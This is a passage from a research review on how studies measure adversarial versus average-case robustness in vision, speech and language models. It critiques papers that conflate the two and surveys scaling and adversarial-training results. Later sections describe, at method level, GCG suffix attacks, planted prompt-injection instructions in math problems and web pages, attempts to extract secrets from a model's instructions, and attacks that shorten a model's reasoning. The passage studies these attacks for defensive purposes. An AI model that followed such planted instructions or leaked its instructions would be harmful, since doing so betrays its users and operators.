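ANLI correlates with capability more strongly than two ability tests correlate with each other on average. AdvGLUE's correlation is about the same as that of the original GLUE questions (61.7%), so the adversarial changes did not make the test noticeably more distinct from general ability. The correlation is lower for AdvGLUE++, which targets newer models. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models. The AdvGLUE++ result is consistent with this, though it could have other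 causes.

Researchers already use some adversarially filtered tests as ordinary ability tests. Hendrycks and colleagues list three of the 12 tests behind the capabilities score (HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA) as adversarially filtered. These three correlate with the score at 84.9% to 88.9%, partly because they are components of it. ANLI is not a component, but its correlation is only slightly lower.

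Despite the 97.9% for ImageNet-A, ImageNet accuracy does not determine a model's accuracy on ImageNet-A. The ResNet-101 and CLIP in the earlier comparison were equally accurate on ImageNet but 74 points apart on ImageNet-A. A few such exceptions are compatible with a very high correlation across 63 models, most of which learned from ImageNet's labels.

### What the negative correlations measure

The evidence that capability doesn't help against real attacks is weaker than it looks in the table, where capability seems to help only on static benchmarks.

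For images, Ren and colleagues calculated the ImageNet-A correlation on standard models and the gradient-attack correlation on adversarially trained ones. This choice makes sense, because nearly all ordinary models would score about zero at 8/255, leaving little to rank. But 52 of the 64 adversarially trained models are versions of four ResNet designs, and nearly all of these versions differ from others of the same design only in the kind and size of the image changes used in training. Training against larger changes usually makes a model more robust and less accurate on ordinary pictures, which by itself tends to produce a negative correlation.

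The four hardened CLIP encoders from the earlier table are an example. In order from most to least accurate on unaltered pictures, they ranked fourth, first, third and second under attack at 4/255. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −40%, although all four models are the same size and started from the same model. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a figure like −41.8% can arise without any difference in scale.

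Ren and colleagues describe jailbreaks as dynamic attacks, but they tested every model with prompts that others had written or computed in advance for different models. TAP and GCG can search for failures of the model under test, but the study did not use them that way. The jailbreak tests were therefore as static as ANLI, so something else must explain why their correlations differ from ANLI's.

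One likely cause is that ANLI requires correct answers, while a jailbreak test only requires a model to avoid producing harmful content, which a weak model may do because it can't follow the request. Among chat models, scores on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, already had a correlation of −18.2% with capability. Among base models, which have not had chat training, the correlation was −65.5%, slightly more negative than the −61.5% with GCG prompts. Much of the negative correlation may therefore come from the ability to carry out harmful requests, with little contribution from the attacks.

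The sample was also small. If the 26 chat models were independent, a correlation of −28.4% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −60% to +12%. But eight of them belong to the Qwen 1.5 series, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that graded models by coin flips would have a correlation near zero. ANLI can be a good test of inference despite its high correlation, but a better score on it is not evidence of better resistance to attacks.

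### Newer models

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. A direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, but two studies from 2026 address parts of the question.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which did not include ImageNet-A, ANLI or AdvGLUE. On several kinds of safety test, including ethics and bias, model rankings agreed more closely with those on ability tests than with each other. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, were exceptions. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

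They also found that tests graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, and that sharing this format predicted agreement between their rankings better than sharing a subject did. This could help explain the contrast in the table, because ANLI and AdvGLUE have fixed correct answers, while jailbreak tests often use a model to judge free-form replies.

The closest newer check on the jailbreak figures found a correlation with the opposite sign. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 forbidden requests in each of three published jailbreak templates. The correlation between resistance to these jailbreaks and scores on two knowledge tests was +8% for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +34% for a larger group of 41, with an interval from +3% to +60%. This shows that "more capable models resist jailbreaks less well" is not a general rule, even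 for fixed prompts. It doesn't show that the relationship has reversed, because the prompts, the measure of capability and the models all differ from those in the 2024 study.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Two of their safety measures had a correlation of −64% across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +2% across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 50% in either direction.

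Their results also show how a fixed jailbreak can stop being useful as a test. With a single role-play template from 2023, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could no longer distinguish between those 11. Developers may have trained their models to recognise well-known templates. A perfect score on this test would not show how a model responds to a new prompt written for it.

### Would the inputs change with the model?

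Replacing the model under test changes the test inputs in an attack but not in a static benchmark. ImageNet-A contains the same 7,500 photographs for every model, and ANLI and AdvGLUE contain the same questions. PGD computes new images for each model because it follows that model's gradients.

Whether a method attacks the model under test or produces a static benchmark depends on how the tester uses it. GCG is an attack on that model if the tester runs the search on it, but produces a static benchmark if the tester reuses strings computed for another model. Similarly, someone could repeat the ImageNet-A procedure for each new model by downloading photographs and keeping the ones it misclassifies. This would be a very limited search for the model's own failures, because it could only find photographs that already exist. The video tests that score a model on its worst frame out of about 20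 are in between, because the recordings are fixed but the frame that counts can change with the model.

If the attacker would use the same inputs with or without a defence, such as a filter or random noise, the attack is static with respect to that defence, even if the attacker computed the inputs from the model's own gradients. Several of the tests of CLIP defences described earlier had this weakness.

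Even if the inputs would change, the attack may be too weak to reveal much. For example, an attack with a single gradient step made CLIP look more robust than it was.

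## Published claims that mix the two measures

A paper can measure average-case robustness correctly and still mislead readers about how well a model resists attacks. The papers discussed here do this in four ways. Some use the word "attack" or "adversarial" for tests that involve no attacker. Some run a real attack but stop it too early. Some average results on attacks and other shifts into one score. Some measure robustness to particular shifts but then write about robustness in general. Most of these papers give enough detail for a careful reader to correct the mistake.

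### Corruptions and drawings counted as attacks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, published by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues in September 2025, makes the most direct claim that scale protects models from attack. They tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. They conclude that "clear, logarithmic scaling laws" govern adversarial robustness.

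The attack success rate is an average over six groups of tests. The table shows the results for one of the 36 models, a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

| Test | What happens to the picture | "Attack success" |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Hue, saturation, contrast or brightness changes by a random amount | 10.3% |
| Geometric masks, version 1 | Semi-transparent circles cover it, at four opacities | 53.3% |
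| Geometric masks, version 2 | Semi-transparent polygons cover it, in seven variants | 37.2% |
| COCO Objects | The object appears on a black or randomly patterned background | 23.4% |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts degrade it | 28.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Nothing (the pictures are drawings and other renditions) | 9.5% |
| Average | | 27.1% |

Zimmerli and colleagues explain in their appendix how they made each test, and none of the procedures uses the model under test. They drew the colour changes at random and laid the same masks over every picture. To cut out the objects, they used a separate detection model and checked the results by hand. All six groups therefore measure average-case robustness.

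The ImageNet-R figure has the least to do with an attack. An attack success rate compares predictions on the same picture before and after an attack, but a drawing in ImageNet-R has no original photograph. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the renditions with accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. The model in the table got 92.3% of the photographs right, so an "attack success rate" of 9.5% means it got about 83.5% of the renditions right. The 9.5% is the usual drop in accuracy under a natural shift, expressed as a share of the accuracy on the photographs.

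The 36 models also include OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The random perturbations turned 9.6% of its correct answers into errors, whereas gradient attacks at 2/255 leave it with almost no correct answers.

Zimmerli and colleagues prefer such changes because people can still recognise what the picture shows, which they consider more important than limiting how far each pixel may change, as most research on attacks does. Someone who wants to get a banned image past a content filter doesn't need the alteration to be invisible, and may know nothing about the filter's parameters. The masks can most justifiably be called attacks, because they imitate the overlays of hCaptcha, a service that tries to keep bots off websites. They also expose a real weakness in the models. With one mask at half opacity, six people still classified 93% of pictures correctly, choosing from ten classes, while a ResNet-50 got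 26% right and a CLIP ViT-B/16 got 69%.

This is a good argument for studying visible changes, but someone who wants to evade a filter could try several alterations and keep the one that worked. None of the six groups allows for this. Zimmerli and colleagues call their threat model black-box, but a black-box attacker can often query the model. In the tests described earlier, an attack using only queries lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 by 22 points.

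The tests come closest to a search in an analysis of which of the 11 masks did the most damage to each model. For DINOv2-G, the model with the lowest average attack success rate (10.3%), the most damaging mask across the whole test set succeeded 26.6% of the time. An attacker who could pick a different mask for each picture would do at least as well, and these tests don't measure how much more damage an attacker with access to gradients would do.

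### How much of the trend comes from data

The figure of 3.2 points needs careful interpretation even as a result about average-case robustness, because larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation among these models is 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the effects of data and model size together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size was still 12.5 points. Over the range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, 0.46 points per tenfold increase adds up to only about two points. Zimmerli and colleagues defend the larger figure by arguing that nobody trains a huge model on a tiny dataset in practice. That makes it a reasonable description of how models differ, but a poor guide to what more data would do for a given model.

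Part of the trend may also reflect ordinary accuracy. A model on the invented line used earlier to explain effective robustness has no effective robustness, whether it scores 76% or 90% on the standard test. But as its score rises from 76% to 90%, the share of its accuracy that it loses under shift falls from 16% to 8%. On ImageNet-R, Zimmerli and colleagues call this share attack success. A more accurate classifier would thus appear more resistant to "attack" without being any more robust than its accuracy predicts.

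More data helped most on ImageNet-R and more moderately on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large training sets contain artistic renditions but few pictures with artificial noise or blur. This agrees with the experiments in which CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended heavily on the renditions in its training data.

The paper also uses the term "adversarial fine-tuning" in an unusual way. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a mix of ordinary pictures and pictures overlaid with masks. This procedure doesn't involve searching for the changes that hurt the network most, so it is closer to ordinary data augmentation. It raised accuracy against similar masks at half opacity from 26% to 87% in the ten-class test, but the protection weakened when the masks had new colours, a change an attacker could easily make.

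The results support the narrower claim that larger models perform better under masks, corruptions and unfamiliar styles. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge the main gap and recommend that future work use gradient-based attacks "to test if these scaling trends hold".

### When "adversarial" is only a name

A shared name can also produce a factual error. In *CYCLIP*, Goel, Rossi and colleagues (2022) changed CLIP's training so that the distances between image embeddings more closely match those between caption embeddings. They count CLIP's results on natural-shift benchmarks among its major successes, but wrongly write that these benchmarks include "adversaries generated using attacks on trained ImageNet models".

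The claim isn't true of any of the paper's four test sets, ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. It probably refers to ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The paper's results don't depend on the claim, and its abstract correctly claims robustness to "natural distribution shifts". But a reader who trusted the sentence would think that CLIP had set records for resisting attacks.

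Goel and colleagues also express their gains as percentages of CLIP's score, without a baseline for standard accuracy. Their 18.2% gain on ImageNet Sketch is an increase from 10.4% to 12.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10.2% in the same relative terms, so at least some of the improvement under shift is to be expected from a better classifier.

Other authors deliberately group the two kinds of test. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey of research on language models, treats adversarial attacks as a synthetic distribution shift, as Taori and colleagues do for images. This grouping is mathematically sound, and the survey also warns that robustness to synthetic shifts may give little or no robustness to natural ones. The grouping becomes a problem only when someone treats a good score on one kind of shift as evidence of robustness to another.

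### Stopping an attack too early

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, object to fixed test sets, partly because researchers can end up selecting models that happen to do well on them. They instead generate new pictures for each model, using that model's gradients to make the pictures difficult. They keep a change only if a majority of several large pretrained models, including CLIP, still recognises the object. Because CLIP helps check the pictures, they also had to consider whether an attacker could fool it.

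An appendix compares CLIP with XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained network, under attacks designed to make each model choose a particular wrong class. It records the probability that each model gave to the right class and to the attacker's target.

| Attack steps | CLIP, right class | CLIP, target | XCiT-L12, right class | XCiT-L12, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 0.5% | 74.4% | 7.3% |
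| 40 | 40.1% | 13.6% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| 60 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 47.6% |
| 80 | 18.1% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 52.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more robust than XCiT-L12, but in the same paragraph they say the attack eventually changes CLIP's answer too, which the last row confirms. They call the attack FGSM, which usually means a single gradient step, although their table covers 80 steps.

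The table shows that the attack fooled XCiT-L12 in fewer steps, but worst-case robustness depends on whether any permitted change fools a model, not on how many steps an attacker needs to find one. Before the attack began, XCiT-L12 gave the target class 14 times as much probability as CLIP did, which also put it at a disadvantage. The appendix gives neither a perturbation budget nor accuracy over a test set, so readers can't tell how many images would still be classified correctly under attack, or whether the changes were of a size that XCiT-L12 was trained to resist. In tests that measured accuracy within a stated budget, adversarial training raised CLIP's accuracy from zero to more than 40%.

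Zhang and colleagues also argue that CLIP can be trusted because its users can protect it by hiding its gradients. This would not stop an attacker who estimates the gradients from CLIP's outputs or downloads a public copy.

Their other reason is that CLIP resists attacks made for other models. As evidence, they cite an experiment that began with images altered by FGSM to fool a ResNet, then applied the usual process of generating difficult images. Their robustness measure for the ResNet changed only from 57.8% to 65.8%, and they infer that CLIP handled the attacked images well. But elsewhere in the paper they say the later style changes probably erased the original attack, in which case the experiment doesn't test CLIP's resistance.

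The paper does present the comparison as a quick experiment, and it doesn't rely on CLIP alone to check its images. Other models also vote, and one of them is adversarially trained. The error affects the paper's claims about CLIP much more than its case for generating new tests.

### Robustness in general

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reports unusually large gains on several robustness tests. A "teacher" network learns from ImageNet's labels, then labels 300 million unlabelled pictures. An equally large or larger "student" network learns from ImageNet and a selection of the newly labelled pictures. During this training, the researchers distort the student's pictures and randomly switch off parts of the network. The student then becomes the next teacher.

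The method raised the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' largest network on ImageNet-A from 49.6% to 83.7% and greatly reduced errors on ImageNet-C. In the introduction, they define robustness as out-of-distribution generalisation, which fits these tests.

The paper also reports direct attacks on the network. Against an attack with a single gradient step and a budget of 2 brightness levels, the method improved accuracy by 11%, and by more at larger budgets. But against PGD with ten steps and a budget of 16, it only raised accuracy from 1.1% to 4.4%, and more steps might have reduced accuracy again.

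Later in the paper, Xie and colleagues write that using unlabelled data improves "accuracy and general robustness", and that this is consistent with arguments that such data can improve adversarial robustness. They omit the qualifier they used in the introduction. The ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C results don't establish general robustness, and the PGD result is evidence against it.

The researchers deserve credit for running the stronger attack and publishing the low score. The attack was allowed changes eight times as large as those that defeat CLIP, so the network might do better against smaller ones. They warn that their unusually large input images make comparisons with other work difficult. Their conclusion names only ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (a related test of small image changes), so the overstatement appears only in a passage about related work.

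Even the ImageNet-A result would have been easier to interpret with a baseline that accounted for standard accuracy. Xie and colleagues' method raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2.9 points. According to Taori and colleagues, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A among models of this quality. One would therefore expect the improvement in standard accuracy alone to bring at least 23 of the 34 points that Xie and colleagues gained on ImageNet-A.

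### One average for attacks and corruptions

A pooled score can also make CLIP look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers in a 2024 benchmark and reported that CLIP's robustness was 11.8% lower on average under synthetic shifts and attacks. That average combines tests such as ImageNet-C with gradient attacks.

Their results for individual attacks show how much an average of this kind can hide. Without an attack, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 is 15.3 points more accurate than the CLIP version. With a budget of 8/255, its lead varies with the type of attack:

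| Attack | Number of attacks | Lead over CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures built against another model | 4 | 14 to 15 points |
| Queries only | 2 | 31 points |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 1 | 12 points |
| Smallest sufficient change (DeepFool) | 1 | 9 points |
| Repeated gradient steps (BIM and MIM) | 2 | 2 points |

The average lead over CLIP across these ten attacks is about 15 points, but this number is hard to interpret. It combines attacks that barely affect either model, attacks that defeat both, and query attacks that hurt CLIP far more. For the ResNet-101 versions, the average lead is only about two points, because CLIP did better on images designed to fool another model. Adding or removing a few attacks could change the conclusion even if the classifiers stayed the same.

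Wang and colleagues say in their conclusion that their finding differs from that of Radford and colleagues, whose original CLIP paper called CLIP more robust than ImageNet models. But the CLIP paper based that claim on tests with natural shifts, as Wang and colleagues note in their introduction. Their results on natural shifts are similar to the CLIP paper's, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

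Wang and colleagues define attacks and distribution shifts separately, so they avoid using one name for both. They also publish the result of every attack, which lets readers see the individual results behind the average. Zimmerli and colleagues publish their separate results too, but they didn't search for the models' weaknesses, so readers can't tell from those results how the models would respond to such a search.

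### How far these cases reach

These papers were chosen as examples of the mixing, so they do not show how common it is. Estimating that would require sampling papers on robustness and comparing each paper's claims with its tests. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) comes closer to a systematic view. It found that the notion of robustness is "ill-defined" and that researchers in different parts of machine learning use related terms in different ways. Both problems make confusion likely, but these findings do not show how often researchers draw mistaken conclusions.

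Mixing the two measures shapes the main conclusions of Zimmerli and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, but in the other papers it affects only a description, an appendix or a remark about related work.

A study can also leave out attacks without mixing the two measures. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. Their summary of the evaluation includes changes such as pose and texture, three-dimensional corruptions, the reliability of the models' confidence, and the detection of unfamiliar classes, but no attacks. The word "holistic" might mislead someone who reads only the title, but Tu and colleagues credit CLIP with robustness to "natural distributional shifts" and cite other work for its behaviour under attack. They also found that CLIP models were more robust than ImageNet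 models on six of ten visual factors and less robust on two, pose and partial views, so even average-case robustness is too varied to describe with one unqualified word.

Researchers were already mixing the two measures before CLIP appeared in 2021. Xie and colleagues wrote about "general robustness" in 2019. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared natural and synthetic shifts, which gave researchers a detailed example of how to report the measures separately, but some still combined them after that.

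### What a sound report states

*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) is a good example of how to report both measures. It compares Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings, with a model trained on LibriSpeech, a much smaller collection that also supplied the test recordings. The scores are word error rates, so lower is better.

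| Input | Whisper small | LibriSpeech model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Random noise as strong as the speech | 52.0% | 89.1% |
| Attack with noise about 1/56 as strong | 75.4% | 75.9% |

Whisper is much more robust than the other model to random noise but no more robust to the attack, which harms its performance more than random noise with 56 times the amplitude. Either of the last two rows alone would give readers the wrong idea of how the two models compare, so a report should give both scores.

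The clean-speech row provides a baseline for accuracy. The two models have almost equally low error rates on clean speech and are broadly similar in size, so the difference under random noise can't simply come from Whisper being the better transcriber. Taori and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline and also recommend testing robust models on natural shifts, so people who work on attacks are equally obliged to report both measures.

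Olivier and Raj state their threat model, in which the attacker has all of Whisper's parameters and may add noise up to a fixed strength relative to the speech. They also state the attack effort, 200 steps on each of 75 recordings. Zhang and colleagues give the number of steps but no limit on the size of the change, so readers can't calculate a robust accuracy.

The last item is **adaptivity**. Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe a sentence of their choice, and at first a standard attack had trouble doing so. Rather than report this as robustness, they looked for the cause, found that the first piece of text in the transcript was especially hard to change, and made the attack concentrate on it. The revised attack made Whisper small produce the exact sentence for 52.9% of the 17 recordings. It succeeded on every recording with the LibriSpeech model, so Whisper did show some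 extra resistance, but the size of the difference is uncertain with so few recordings.

Olivier and Raj also report results for a defence that adds random noise to the recording before Whisper transcribes it. The defence lowered a smaller Whisper model's error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised its error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. They don't say whether the attacker took the added noise into account. Until someone tests the defence against an attacker who does, the 35.6% could understate the error rate under attack.

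Researchers who can't run attacks can still publish useful results if they state what they tested. Zimmerli and colleagues could have written that larger models made fewer errors under fixed masks, corruptions and changes of style, and that nobody had yet attacked these models to see whether the trend held.

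## What scale does when models are attacked directly

Testing whether scale protects models from attack requires models of several sizes and a separate search for the failures of each one. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write that bigger ordinary training runs have brought "limited (if any) improvements" in adversarial robustness. They cite, among other evidence, the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found on jailbreak tests, but this is weak support because those tests used prompts prepared in advance for other models.

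CLIP fits the description better, since attacks at 2/255 reduce the accuracy of both its small and large versions to about 0%. But if every model scores zero, nobody can tell whether the larger ones are slightly harder to attack. Language models are more useful for this question because attacks on them often succeed only part of the time.

### Model size without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of model sizes. It reports attacks on ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models are fairly weak, but they share a design and a training set of about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models are stronger. Their developers trained them on 18 trillion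 tokens and have not released the data.

Most of the tests were classification tasks with two possible answers. The models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, whether two passwords matched, or whether the first of two words was longer. Two harder tasks used people's judgements about which replies were helpful and which were harmless. Howe and colleagues first trained each model on 20,000 examples of the task. After training on the spam task, the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly and the largest 99%.

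Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, so a small model's ordinary mistakes don't look like a lack of robustness. Their main attack was GCG, which they used to add ten tokens to the end of each text. They ran GCG's search on the model under test, separately for every text.

The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the word-length task, size gave no protection. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

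Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and the harmlessness task, but not on spam, and the helpfulness task showed no clear trend. The differences were smaller than for Pythia, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study is only 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Two other attacks on Pythia gave similarly mixed results.

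Larger models are sometimes more robust, but a developer can't count on this for a new task. A researcher could have reported a strong link between scale and robustness after testing only film reviews, or no link after testing only word lengths.

Scale helped most consistently when Howe and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5 models answer harmful requests they had refused. Each larger model resisted better than the one before. But these models had already gone through safety training, and the researchers believe the larger ones had learned more from it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

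Attackers can use more computation too. At every model size, the attack succeeded more often when the search ran longer. Attacking a larger model takes more computation because each step of the search runs the model. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more steps, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. For Qwen2.5, then, attacking a larger model takes more computation mostly because the model takes more computation to run, which is also true for its owner.

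### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples using the current version of the model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary texts.

Adversarial training worked far better than adding parameters. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas the CLIP encoders lost several points or more after adversarial training.

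Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. They still needed more computation in total, because each round took more. The training also helped large and small models in similar proportion. Large models that began with an advantage kept it, but it did not grow.

A defence is more useful if it also works against attacks that the developer did not train on. Models of every size that were trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker search-based attack. Training on random changes prepared models much less well for a search-based attack. When Howe and colleagues trained models on texts with random tokens added, GCG's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less.

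Scale did help the defence carry over to a slightly different attack, but not to a very different one. The models had trained on attacks that added tokens at the end of a text. When the attacker put the tokens 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, though the researchers ran this test only once because it was expensive.

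Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of spam examples after different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every Pythia model, so if the defender doubles the computation used for training, the attacker can reach the same success rate with less than double. If the slope were one half, for example, a defender who used 100 times more computation would force the attacker to use only ten times more.

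The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear. Their calculation covers only one way of generating training examples, and they note that more efficient methods could make the trend more favourable to the defender. It also covers only classifiers, whose errors are easy to define, and the balance may be different for systems that write long answers or use tools.

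### The plateau on CIFAR-10

In computer vision, researchers have been scaling up adversarial training for longer. Much of this work uses the small images of CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. One 2019 entry scores 59.5%. By early 2024 the record was about 71%, although the best ordinary classifiers got nearly every unaltered image right.

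Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether more scale could close the gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. Each training step cost about nine times as much as an ordinary one, because it included a ten-step attack. They then fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, for synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

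L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, which here combines errors on ordinary and attacked pictures. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The researchers estimated the other five values from their experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large both become. E is higher when the pictures are of lower quality.

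The formula implied that a developer with 100 times more computation should make both the network and the dataset about ten times larger. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6% accuracy under attack, about one point higher. A much larger training run reached 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on unaltered pictures.

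The same formula predicts that further progress will be slow. In one version of the fit, 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the computation behind the 73.7% result, would bring the loss to 0.53, and no amount of computation would bring it below 0.48. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching average human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

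They looked for the cause of this limit in the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, tried to classify the pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

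In these cases the attack had changed the picture's content. A perturbation budget is supposed to prevent this, but 8/255 is evidently too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker optimises the changes against a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.5%, assuming that people would correctly classify all the attacked pictures the network got right. This is close to the predicted plateau, but only three people took part, all from the research team, so the agreement could be partly luck.

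Invalid pictures explain why the benchmark's ceiling is below 100%, but they don't explain most of the network's errors. Excluding these pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, so the network still makes many mistakes that people don't.

### ImageNet and web-scale adversarial training

CIFAR-10 may understate what scale can do, because larger images and richer datasets leave more room for improvement. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced a way to train very large networks adversarially on web-scale data with less compute. Its best network raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points. Zaremba and colleagues report that network's accuracy as 71% under attack at 4/255 and 83.9% on unaltered images. It has about a billion parameters and trained on about five billion examples.

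This network is a ViT-g, the same type as the large OpenCLIP model that scored zero under attack at 2/255, half the budget used here. Both were trained on huge collections of web images. The comparison is inexact because the OpenCLIP model wasn't trained specifically for ImageNet, but neither its size nor its ordinary accuracy suggested how badly it would do under attack. Scale greatly improved worst-case robustness when the developers used it for adversarial training.

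### More computation at answer time

Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They varied how long each model reasoned, without any adversarial training for the tasks. Because the model stayed the same, the results are easier to interpret than a comparison between a small model and a large one.

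In the main tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked section of text. The attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Some attacks were the same for every model, while others were adaptive, including one in which another language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure.

For a given amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model answered a question from a web page containing planted instructions. In some of the mathematical tests, a little extra reasoning made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needed it to work out what the attacker wanted. With still more reasoning, the success rate fell.

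Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance and doesn't require the developer to predict the attack. But when the attacker adaptively sought help with harmful requests, a few attempts were enough to succeed at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to unclear rules about what the model should refuse, which more reasoning can't settle.

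Long reasoning isn't always a good sign in an individual case either. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers think the model got stuck in unproductive loops. They also found that an attacker can sometimes make a model reason less, and that this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

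### Open models and visible reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by ending it and asking for an answer when a model reached its limit, and by adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue if it stopped early.

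QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in its input when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. With the same increase, it went from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions to resisting about 80%. On harmful requests, longer reasoning made little difference to any of the models. All three tests used fixed sets of inputs, so the improvements they show are against attacks like those in the sets. An attacker who adapted to the longer reasoning might undo some of the improvement.

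These figures cover only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning for the unwanted content, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose from 100 to 16,000.

They offer a simple mathematical explanation. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the probability that L tokens reveal something is at least

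1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one bad token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The second measure is similar to the worst-of-k error described earlier, because a single bad token in the reasoning counts as a failure. More reasoning improves the model's decision but also gives it more chances to fail this test.

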